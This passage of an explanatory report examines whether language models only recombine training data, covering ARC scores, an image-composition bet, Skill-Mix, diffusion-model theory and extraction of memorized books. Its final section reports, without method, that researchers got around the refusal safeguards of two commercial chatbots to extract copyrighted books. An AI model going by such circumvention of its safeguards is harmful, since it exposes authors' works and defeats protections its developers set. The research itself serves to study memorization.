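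*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) concludes that GPT-4 is "at present" utterly incapable of reasoning, though its title can sound like a claim about all models. This report gives it no verdict, for the same reason it gave none to Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. Earlier that year, the paper's author had written that language models are not mere stochastic parrots.

Marcus's more general predictions have done better than his examples. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still produce fluent hallucinations (confident false statements), and OpenAI admitted when it released GPT-4 that the model did. He has also said that scaling (training larger models on more data) would not by itself solve hallucinations and reasoning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who appears to be Marcus wrote that this still seems true. Another reader replied that current models handle all the examples Marcus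 once used to support the claim.

Both can be right. Marcus explained in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025) that he cares about the kind of failure, not the particular sentence. That is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can always find a new sentence that models get wrong. A reader of the LessWrong post argued that if some class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to build a test that models keep failing year after year.

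### Chollet's puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, since developers can produce skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on things small children know, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and nearly every puzzle has its own rule. Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret to prevent contamination, so ARC came closer than most tests to meeting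 the conditions for checking the familiar-task version of the claim.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger effort, scored about 5% in 2024. Chollet set out his explanation in June 2024, when he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than a million dollars for solving ARC. In his view, a language model stores a huge library of small procedures and can fetch one or blend several that lie close together. Training on more text, he argued, enlarges the library but does not help with a puzzle whose procedure is still missing. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly calls what these models do "approximate retrieval". Chollet proposed combining neural networks with a search for new procedures.

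The scores since 2020 fit that view quite well. They come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences between scores mean little.

| When | System | What it added to next-token training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2020 | Winner of a public contest | No language model: a search through combinations of hand-written operations | 20% |
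| 2024 | GPT-4o | Training to follow instructions | 5% |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o with Ryan Greenblatt's method | Thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, checked against the examples | 50% |
| November 2024 | Best contest entry | Further training on each puzzle as the system met it | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, test version | Reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, with several attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
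| December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computing | Many more attempts | 87.5% |

Chollet and Knoop had set a score of 85% as the threshold for the main prize, but o3 used far more computing than the contest allowed. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but using them makes the comparison with GPT-4o harder to interpret. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 used less computing and scored about 53%.

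Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that the model could adapt to tasks it had never seen, although it still failed some very easy puzzles. He attributed its success to an ability to recombine what it had learned while working on a problem, which he thought earlier models lacked. He had already said that a successful system would need this ability, whereas people who say that AI "only recombines" usually mean it as an insult.

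He guessed that o3 searched through chains of reasoning, guided by a second model. OpenAI researchers described it more simply, as a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Either way, the o3 result refutes the familiar-task version of the claim for that system, at least for puzzles as different from one another as these.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Models that answered without reasoning at length scored about 0%, and the reasoning models of the time scored in single digits. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 the following month. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal by experiment, and the score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. The leading models scored below 1% at launch.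 But scores on ARC-AGI-2 were nearly as low eleven months before Gemini's result, so a low score at launch is poor evidence that a gap will last.

### The image bet

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It captured the mood of a description and got the parts right, but it was bad at combining them as instructed, a skill called compositionality. When Alexander asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, he got a creature half woman and half raven. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems, and expected them to go away after a few months of research.

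His reader Vitor thought the problem was much deeper and came from the lack of an "actual internal world model". He wrote that truly solving it "seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building general AI, and offered to bet.

The terms are in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. On June 1, 2025, the best image model available would get five prompts and produce ten images for each:

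- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

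Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. The stake was $100, though Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gives it as $3,000. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

DALL-E 2 managed none of the five. In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had managed three and that he had therefore won in three months. Google had announced Imagen before the bet began, but it had taken Alexander that long to get access. Because Imagen would not draw people, he had replaced them with robots. His readers objected that the pictures were not right. Surge AI's professional labellers checked them and accepted only the cat. They said the llama's bell was unclear, the farmer hardly looked like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

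In January 2024, Surge judged that DALL-E 3 had got two of the five prompts right. Forecasters on prediction markets had put the chance that Alexander would win the bet in 2023 at 62%. Late in 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, though Alexander gave it three in July 2025. On the final day of the bet, ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

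Vitor lost the bet, but the problems took more than two years to go away, not a few months as Alexander had thought. When Alexander first announced victory, he had accepted a robot with a hat as a farmer, which shows how easily a person with money on the outcome can misjudge the evidence.

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but disputed Alexander's opening claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. He also found new failures within minutes. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, it failed four times in a row.

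Contamination probably doesn't explain the win. DALL-E 3 still failed three of the prompts after they had been public for a year and a half. Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a new scene, a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. His one-armed man is a different sort of request because it contradicts nearly every picture of a person, much like the requests for watches that chatbots kept setting to ten past ten. Alexander also found a prompt that 4o couldn't manage, with a fox, a newspaper headline, a basketball, a raven and a key. He compared this failure to the limits of human working memory, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

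Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a new bet. That deadline is a year away, and Marcus has not defined "easy to find" exactly enough to judge the prediction.

### Does a changed system prove the critics right?

Critics often reply that a later success does not count against them, because developers had to change the system to get it. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses the same fact to argue nearly the opposite, that people who still call today's systems stochastic parrots mislead the public.

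The reply does not work for every claim. Bender and Koller had said that no pure language model could do certain sums, and GPT-3 did them without any added parts. LeCun's claim covered any system trained on text, however powerful. Both claims therefore covered the systems that later proved them wrong.

Chollet said in advance that scaling alone would fail on his ARC puzzles, and that a system would need to search for new procedures while working on each one. Every high score up to the end of 2024 came from a system that did something of this sort. He was right that this search was needed, although he may have underestimated how soon someone would build it, since the o3 result came six months after he launched the ARC Prize.

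Marcus was also partly right. He concluded from GPT-2's mistakes that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches", and the improvements in reasoning did need more than extra training text. But he has long favored systems that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. Letting a model run code is a step in that direction, while reinforcement learning only changes how the same kind of neural network is trained.

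For the image bet, the reply nearly counts against the people who make it. Some of Alexander's readers had said that getting a prompt exactly right would need an entirely new paradigm beyond language models. OpenAI did change the method, but the new one was more like a language model's. DALL-E 2, which had failed, produced a picture by gradually removing noise from it. ChatGPT 4o, which succeeded, uses the same model that handles the text to generate the picture in pieces, predicting each from the ones before.

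It is also hard to say how much an added method such as reinforcement learning contributes. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to learn from, as Qu's work on digit puzzles showed, so a critic who gives it all the credit has to explain where the first correct answers came from.

The main weakness of the reply is that claims limited to "scaling alone" may never be tested, because companies add whatever works and won't leave reinforcement learning out of a billion-dollar model just to test a claim. Such a claim can be true and still be useless for predicting what next year's systems will do. Someone who made plans in 2022 based on the claim that language models could not reason would not have been helped in 2025 by learning that it applied only to next-token training.

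Greenblatt's method raised GPT-4o's score on ARC from 5% to 50% only because a computer ran thousands of the model's programs and discarded the bad ones, so the whole system deserves credit for the result. GPT-4o generated the ideas but could not have identified the correct ones.

### Blurry copies and new ideas

In February 2023, in *The New Yorker*, Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and software fills the gaps with a plausible guess. He thought language models did the same to text, and compared their hallucinations to the errors of a Xerox photocopier that had printed the same floor area on three rooms of a house plan. This is a softened form of the copying version, in which the output paraphrases the training data instead of copying it exactly.

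In 2023, Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. He predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep the output of language models out of GPT-4's training data, because training on it would degrade the model, much as repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades the image. OpenAI never published that data, so outsiders can't check whether he was right.

But Chiang also said that if a model's text was good enough to train new models on, people should have more confidence in its quality. In June 2023 Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a small programming model, partly on textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5, and it did better than many much larger models. Training on selected model output has since become routine, so by Chiang's own test, good model output is not just a degraded copy. He was right about careless use, though. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024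 that models trained repeatedly on unselected output from earlier models get worse.

The version of the claim that says models cannot produce new ideas has lasted longest, partly because few people who hold it say what would count as a new idea. In August 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, asked Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei why models that had memorized so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a person who knew that much medicine would notice that a treatment for one illness should work on another. Patel was asking about the models of the day, so this report gives no verdict on his question. In December of that year Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, which found larger solutions to a long-studied problem about sets of points than mathematicians had known. FunSearch was a changed system because it combined a language model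 with a program that checked and scored everything the model wrote.

Also in December 2023, Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, described colleagues who were confident that language models would never reach the heights of human creativity. They thought such models just put old ideas into a "statistical blender". Aaronson wrote that he didn't know whether they were right. He had been badly wrong himself in 2009, when he said human-level AI might be thousands of years away.

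The physicist Mark Srednicki suggested a more exact test in the comments. He wanted an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. The theorem describes how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians first proved it with complex analysis, and decades later found the elementary proof, which doesn't use complex analysis. This is a good test of discovery, but it is hard to run because the proof is in textbooks and therefore in the training data. Running it would require a model trained only on texts from before 1948.

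Davis also replied there. He said that in 2010, 2016 and 2019 he had not foreseen the boom in generative AI, and he called his record on predictions of all kinds "dismal". In about 1988, for example, he had been perfectly confident that nothing like YouTube would ever exist.

Wolf's essay of March 2025, *The Einstein AI Model*, is the most careful statement of the no-new-ideas version on this list. He had been an excellent student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, and he concluded that answering hard questions and asking new ones are different talents. He wrote that AI companies were building very obedient students. He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge assumptions in its training data and develop a small hint into a bold proposal. His claim could therefore still be true even if a model solved every problem that mathematicians gave it.

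No system has met Wolf's challenge if it requires a question on the scale of Einstein's, though most human researchers would not pass that test either. If an ordinary fruitful question is enough, experts would have to decide case by case. Marcus has attached a date to his doubts. According to a reader of Astral Codex Ten, one of his bets is on whether AI can produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-worthy discovery by the end of 2027.

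The record of these claims is still a biased sample, because people who look for failed predictions will find them. *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 Portside newsletter, describes a journalist's habit of bookmarking confident statements that language models can't do something. She reports that these turn out to be false reasonably often, sometimes immediately. Experts used to tell her that deep learning would never be useful for programming. She also thought that people who expected human-level AI within a few years were overconfident.

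## Can a system that learns from examples produce something new?

Failed predictions about particular tasks do not settle whether learning from examples limits what a model can produce. Sutton argued that it does in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from June 2026. He opened with an old joke about a review that calls a researcher's work novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this is true of generative AI, which he defines as any program that learns from many examples to produce similar text, images or video.

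Such a program can continue in several ways at each step, and it chooses among them partly at random. Sutton reasoned that the output is good when it follows the training data, because the data came from people or the real world, and new when it follows chance. He concluded that it is never both at once. He doesn't mind this for most purposes, since nobody wants a summary to contain anything new, and an imitation can be worth having if it is cheaper or faster than the original. But he called the limitation devastating for science and mathematics.

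In his view, imitation lacks discovery, which takes three steps: producing many different candidates (variation), finding out which of them work (evaluation), and keeping those (selective retention). Evolution and the scientific method both work this way. A generative model has variation, but imitation gives it no way to judge what it has produced, so it can't keep the best. People often supply the missing steps, so someone who asks for twenty pictures and saves one has made a discovery together with the program.

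Sutton applied this limit only to some AI systems. He listed others that have found things both new and good, including AlphaGo (for move 37), AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He added that some language models have gone beyond imitation. Reinforcement learning on checked answers includes all three of his steps, so his limit applies to base models but has little bearing on most of the models people use. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* leaves open how far the remedy works outside games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

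### Data and chance in the same output

A single output can draw on both the training data and chance, though Sutton treats them as rival sources, so that more of one means less of the other. Suppose a program rolls dice to pick two long numbers and then adds them by the usual rule. The sum is correct because the program followed the rule, and probably nobody has written it down before, because the numbers were picked by chance. GPT-3 did something close to this when it solved three-digit additions, few of which were in its training data. "Never both" holds only if a model takes particular passages from its data and no rules, which is the point in dispute.

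Sutton could fairly answer that a new sum is not creative. But his claim would then change from "imitation can't produce anything new and good" to something like the no-new-ideas version, which is harder to refute and rules out much less.

AlphaFold fits awkwardly on Sutton's list, because he says that supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers, can't lead to discovery on its own. AlphaFold learned mostly this way, from protein structures that laboratories had worked out. Yet it has accurately predicted the structures of many proteins that nobody had measured, without testing possible structures against nature and keeping the ones that worked.

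Another objection, from the machine learning researcher François Fleuret, is that the writing models imitate includes people having new ideas. To perfectly predict what a good scientist would write next on an unsolved problem, a model would have to solve it. This shows that imitation has no limit in principle. It doesn't show how close real training gets, and published writing is a poor record of how people think, because they usually leave out failed attempts. Patel made a related point when he interviewed Sutton in 2025. When Sutton said that language models are about mimicking people, Patel replied that a model would need some understanding of the world to mimic trillions of words of text.

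People also write reviews, corrections and marked homework, so a model that imitates this writing may learn to evaluate work too. Experiments can test whether it does so well enough to be useful.

Sutton extended his argument to the training procedure. Developers start a neural network with small random numbers, then adjust them by a method that involves no further chance. He thinks the random start provides variation only once, and that after this variation fades, networks gradually lose their ability to learn. To counter this, his group periodically resets a little-used part of the network to random values.

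### Skills that have never met

A model could also produce something new by combining skills it has never seen together. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain why next-token training should lead to this. They assumed that understanding any piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the causal "because" and know something about councilmen and demonstrations. The theory tests understanding with multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?"

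Arora and Goyal's argument starts from the measured rate at which models improve. They look only at the avoidable part of a model's error, because no model can predict text perfectly when the writer could always have chosen another word. Under the formula they use, a model with ten times as many internal numbers and ten times as much training text has about half the avoidable error.

If each text requires a random mix of skills, not many skills can have most of their texts among the model's remaining mistakes. The theory can therefore guarantee, for example, that at least 80% of skills have at most 16% of their texts among the mistakes.

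The argument extends from single skills to combinations by joining texts together. Suppose a model gets 10% of texts wrong and a version ten times larger gets 5% wrong. If the texts are joined in random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the joined texts, and each joined text can count as one that uses random pairs of skills. The larger model then has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase in size gives the same guarantee for groups of four.

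A sceptic would dispute some of this proof's assumptions. The formula for error describes performance on new text of the same kind as the training data, so Arora and Goyal assume that much generalization, based on experiments. They also make the simplifying assumption that skills are mixed at random, and their proof doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Counting the combinations

Simple counting shows why a model would need to go beyond the combinations in its data. The number of ways to choose 5 skills from a list of 1,000 is

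(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A training collection of 15 trillion tokens holds 150 billion passages of 100 tokens. If every passage shows five skills, and no two passages show the same five, the collection covers 150 billion combinations, or about 2% of all possible combinations. A model that could handle any five skills on request would have to handle many combinations it had never seen.

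The 2% figure depends heavily on how many skills each passage shows. A passage with six skills contains 6 different sets of five, and one with eight contains 56. At eight skills each, 150 billion passages could cover every set of five, but only with almost no repeats, and real writing uses the same common combinations over and over. The argument also holds if the test requires eight skills instead of five. Even if every passage showed 20 skills, the collection could cover less than 0.1% of the possible sets of eight.

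So some combinations must be missing from the data, but that doesn't show that any model can handle them, because the count would be the same for a program that failed on every unfamiliar one.

### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested models on random combinations of language skills and topics. It used 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, that would have appeared in a model's training data through Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. Each question asks for a short passage on a random topic that shows several random skills in fewer sentences than there are skills.

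For one question, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote a boast by a duelist, who said that his victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall, that he was nimble like most duelists of his reputation, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer was four sentences long instead of three, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to check. The researchers took more than seven minutes per question when they tried the four-skill version themselves.

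A passage got full marks only if it showed every skill, kept to the topic and the length, and made sense. GPT-4 did the marking, and the researchers spot-checked it. These are GPT-4's own results, counting the best of three attempts at each question:

| Skills requested | Full marks | Full marks, with no credit for a skill the passage names | The same, without the 17 commonest skills |
|---|---|---|---|
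| 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| 4 | 52% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| 6 | 29% | 19% | 8% |

Under the strictest rules, GPT-3.5 managed 4% with three skills and nothing with four.

Yu and colleagues measured how often the skills and topics occur in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, to estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new combinations. They estimated that at most 7% of the combinations of five skills and a topic would have appeared there. GPT-4 got 12% right under the strictest rules, so even if it succeeded on every combination in RedPajama, more than a third of its successes would be on combinations missing from it. With six skills, only about 0.1% of the combinations would have appeared in RedPajama, and GPT-4 got 8% right.

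The five-skill result is shaky. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 11% for a collection of 2 trillion tokens, which leaves almost no margin. The six-skill result is much safer, because a collection fifteen times the size of RedPajama would raise the share only from 0.1% to 1.5%. All of these estimates assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs.

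Yu and colleagues also let each model review its first answer, and found that the second answer could be much better. This review is a modest form of the evaluation that Sutton says generative AI lacks. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human ratings as well as text, so the result does not show that imitation alone is enough.

### Learning to combine, and failing to

Zhao and colleagues tried to teach smaller models to combine skills. They trained two models on about 14,000 passages written by GPT-4, none with more than three skills. The passages that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The test used other kinds, such as logic and everyday physics, which the models had practiced only one at a time. On questions that required three of these skills, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B's from 8% to 49%. With five skills, more than any training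 passage had shown, Mistral's score rose from 1% to 13%, while LLaMA's reached only 2%.

Practice with single skills did not explain the gain. It raised LLaMA's success rate with one skill from 46% to 87%, but with three skills only from 4% to 5%. The models seem to have learned something about combining skills in general. GPT-4 might have favored text that resembled its own, so the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, grade the answers too. Its grades were higher but showed the same improvement. The researchers caution that the skills they tested were all fairly closely related.

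Experiments have had mixed results on whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a small Llama model the statistical syllogism and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) one at a time, storing each as a new word in its vocabulary. When they put both words in one prompt, the model usually showed both skills in the same passage, without any joint training. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), separately learned skills worked together mainly if they had also been trained together. Training a skill alongside some skills did not help it work with others. It mostly did not help even with the same skill, if that skill had been retrained from a different random start.

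Part of the difference may be that any language model's training data includes many arguments of both kinds, so the Llama model perhaps needed only a better way to use skills it had partly learned.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. *Composition-RL* (2026) built training problems by chaining two questions, the second of which needed the answer to the first. The trained models did better on chains of three questions and on ordinary tests. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training helped little on tasks that needed an operation the model had not practiced. Training on data structures that sort items along a single line helped only weakly with those that sort points in several dimensions, where the model also has to split the points along a chosen dimension. Gains were also modest when the problems were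 reworded as everyday situations.

These models could often recombine what they had been trained on, but they did not learn an operation that was missing from their training. The no-new-ideas version of the claim predicts this result, although experiments on a handful of operations can't show what a model would do after training on millions of varied tasks.

### How image generators make new pictures from old ones

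It is very hard to follow how a language model puts together a new passage. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out how some simple image generators make new pictures, precisely enough to predict individual ones.

To train a diffusion model, developers gradually cover pictures with random noise. The network learns to change each pixel of a noisy picture to make it slightly cleaner. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and makes many such changes.

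There is an exact formula for the best possible way to do this. Call the noisy picture *x*. The formula compares *x* with every training image *y*, after shrinking *y* by a factor *a* that matches the noise level, and gives each image a weight proportional to

exp( −|*x* − *a*·*y*|² ÷ 2(1 − *a*²) ).

Each training image's weight is the probability that *x* started out as that image, and the weights add up to one. The formula then moves *x* toward the weighted average of the training images. Early on, many images have some weight. But as *x* moves toward one of them, that image's weight grows and pulls *x* closer, until *x* matches it exactly.

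A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could therefore only copy its training images. Anything new in a real model's images must come from doing the task imperfectly, and Kamb and Ganguli wanted to know why models fall short in such a useful way.

Kamb and Ganguli found the reason in two limits of convolutional networks, a common design for image programs. When a convolutional network changes a pixel, it uses only a small window of the picture around that pixel. It also applies the same rule everywhere, so it mostly has no information about where the window is in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best formula that obeys both limits. It resembles the ideal formula, except that it compares the window around each pixel with every window of that size in every training image.

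Distant parts of the picture now develop separately and can come to match pieces of different training images, but neighboring windows overlap, so adjacent pieces have to fit together. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a "patch mosaic". They proved that each pixel ends up with exactly the color at the center of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of three by three pixels. The ideal formula can produce only those two images, while the local formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority color of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

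To test the theory, the researchers gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. They used four collections of very small images: handwritten digits, clothing, faces, and a mixture of animals and vehicles. The formula typically accounted for roughly 90% to 96% of the variation in the network's picture. The only part of the formula they had fitted to the networks was the window size, which shrinks as the picture gets cleaner.

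The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one place without information about how many legs there already are.

These networks literally make pictures by recombining pieces of their training data, much as Emmy made mazurkas by joining fragments of Chopin wherever the notes matched. The pictures are still new, so a system that only recombines can produce something new, at least when the pieces are this small and can fit together in so many ways.

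The theory fits less well when a network includes attention, a mechanism used in many modern generators that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such network, the theory's formula accounted for about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for the ideal formula that only copies. In most cases, the network seemed to turn the mosaic predicted by the theory's formula into a recognizable object. Kamb and Ganguli left a full account of attention to later work and did not test generators that follow written prompts.

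### From stored examples to new ones

Patches alone don't explain how a picture holds together as a whole. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) studied data with several levels, in which small parts make up larger ones. Favero showed that diffusion models can learn to build new examples level by level. The number of training examples they need grows at a manageable rate as the data gets larger, whereas it would grow exponentially if the model had to see every arrangement. The theory also predicts an abrupt change partway through generation, which Favero confirmed for both images and text.

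The variety of the training examples matters too. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), researchers listed every combination of a few values of two visual skills, trained image models on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. Adding new combinations to the training data helped more than adding more images of the combinations already there.

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, studied how generated pictures change as the training set grows. Pham classed a picture as memorized if it was very close to a training image, as "spurious" if it was not close to any training image but the model kept producing it, and as new otherwise. With few training images, the models mostly copied. Once there were more images than a model could store, spurious pictures appeared, then gave way to new ones as the training set grew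 further. Larger networks could store more images, so they needed more training data before they stopped copying.

Pham also trained a model on points that lay on a circle. With two points, the model stored those two. With nine, it also began to settle on points that were not in its data. With 1,000, its outputs spread along the whole circle, including the gaps between the training points. The outputs in the gaps were new, and they were correct in the sense that they lay on the same circle as the data, although the model had learned only from examples and nothing had scored its outputs or picked out the best. Nothing in the training would have led the model to draw a different curve.

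## How much output is copied from the training data

Pham could tell new points from stored ones because the whole training set lay on one circle. For a language model, the same comparison requires searching trillions of words of training data, which few developers publish. Courts as well as researchers need to know how much output is copied. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, report that plaintiffs tend to describe language models as giant copy machines that store books and recombine them, while the companies say that models hold only statistical correlations. The plaintiffs' description is close to the copying version of the recombination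 claim, and it fits a few books very well and most books hardly at all.

### How researchers test for copying

Researchers measure memorization by trying to get a model to reproduce training text in its output, which is called extraction, because they can't read stored passages directly from the model. They usually take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A match shows that the model has memorized the passage, but a failure is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may have memorized passages that nobody has found a way to extract.

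Fifty tokens is about 37 words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that shorter matches can be coincidences or common phrases. Sometimes the prompt also supplies the text, as when a user gives a chatbot the first line of *Harry Potter* and tells it to repeat the line.

In 2021, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2. They then found that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage if the model is larger, the passage occurs more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), could reproduce at least 1% of its training data.

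Cooper and colleagues found the same three effects in books. Small models generally memorized less than large ones. The seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. For one of the seven, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, 50-token prompts extracted about 12.5% of the novel and 800-token prompts extracted nearly 80%.

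Because a model's choices are partly random, a single try can miss a passage that it would produce on the next one. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the chance of getting the whole continuation, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each of its 50 tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all 50 is about 0.5%. A passage counted as extracted if this chance, *p*, was at least 0.1%, which takes an average probability of about 87% per token.

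Because that threshold may seem low, they tested it on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it. In one novel, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a roughly one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could continue only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

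### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues ran this test along the full length of 200 books on 14 open models, which anyone can download. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had used for training. Memorization varied widely between books. Extracted passages covered 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 2% of most of the 200 books. For *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was below 0.4%.

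The amount copied also varied by model. Two models about the size of Llama 3.1 70B, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, reproduced only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*.

These results mean the model has memorized the book in separate passages, but anyone extracting it this way would already need half the text for the prompts. So the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. Their program supplied the chapter headings, and the model wrote out the rest of *Harry Potter*'s 304 pages almost word for word.

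Commercial chatbots are harder to test because companies train them to refuse such requests and filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the percentage of each book they recovered. A dash means they did not reach the stage of asking for the whole book.

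| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | – |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 4.0 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 |
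| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | under 1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | under 1 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | under 1 | 1.3 | under 1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | under 1 | 0 | under 1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | under 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| *Catch-22* | under 1 | under 1 | 0 | – |

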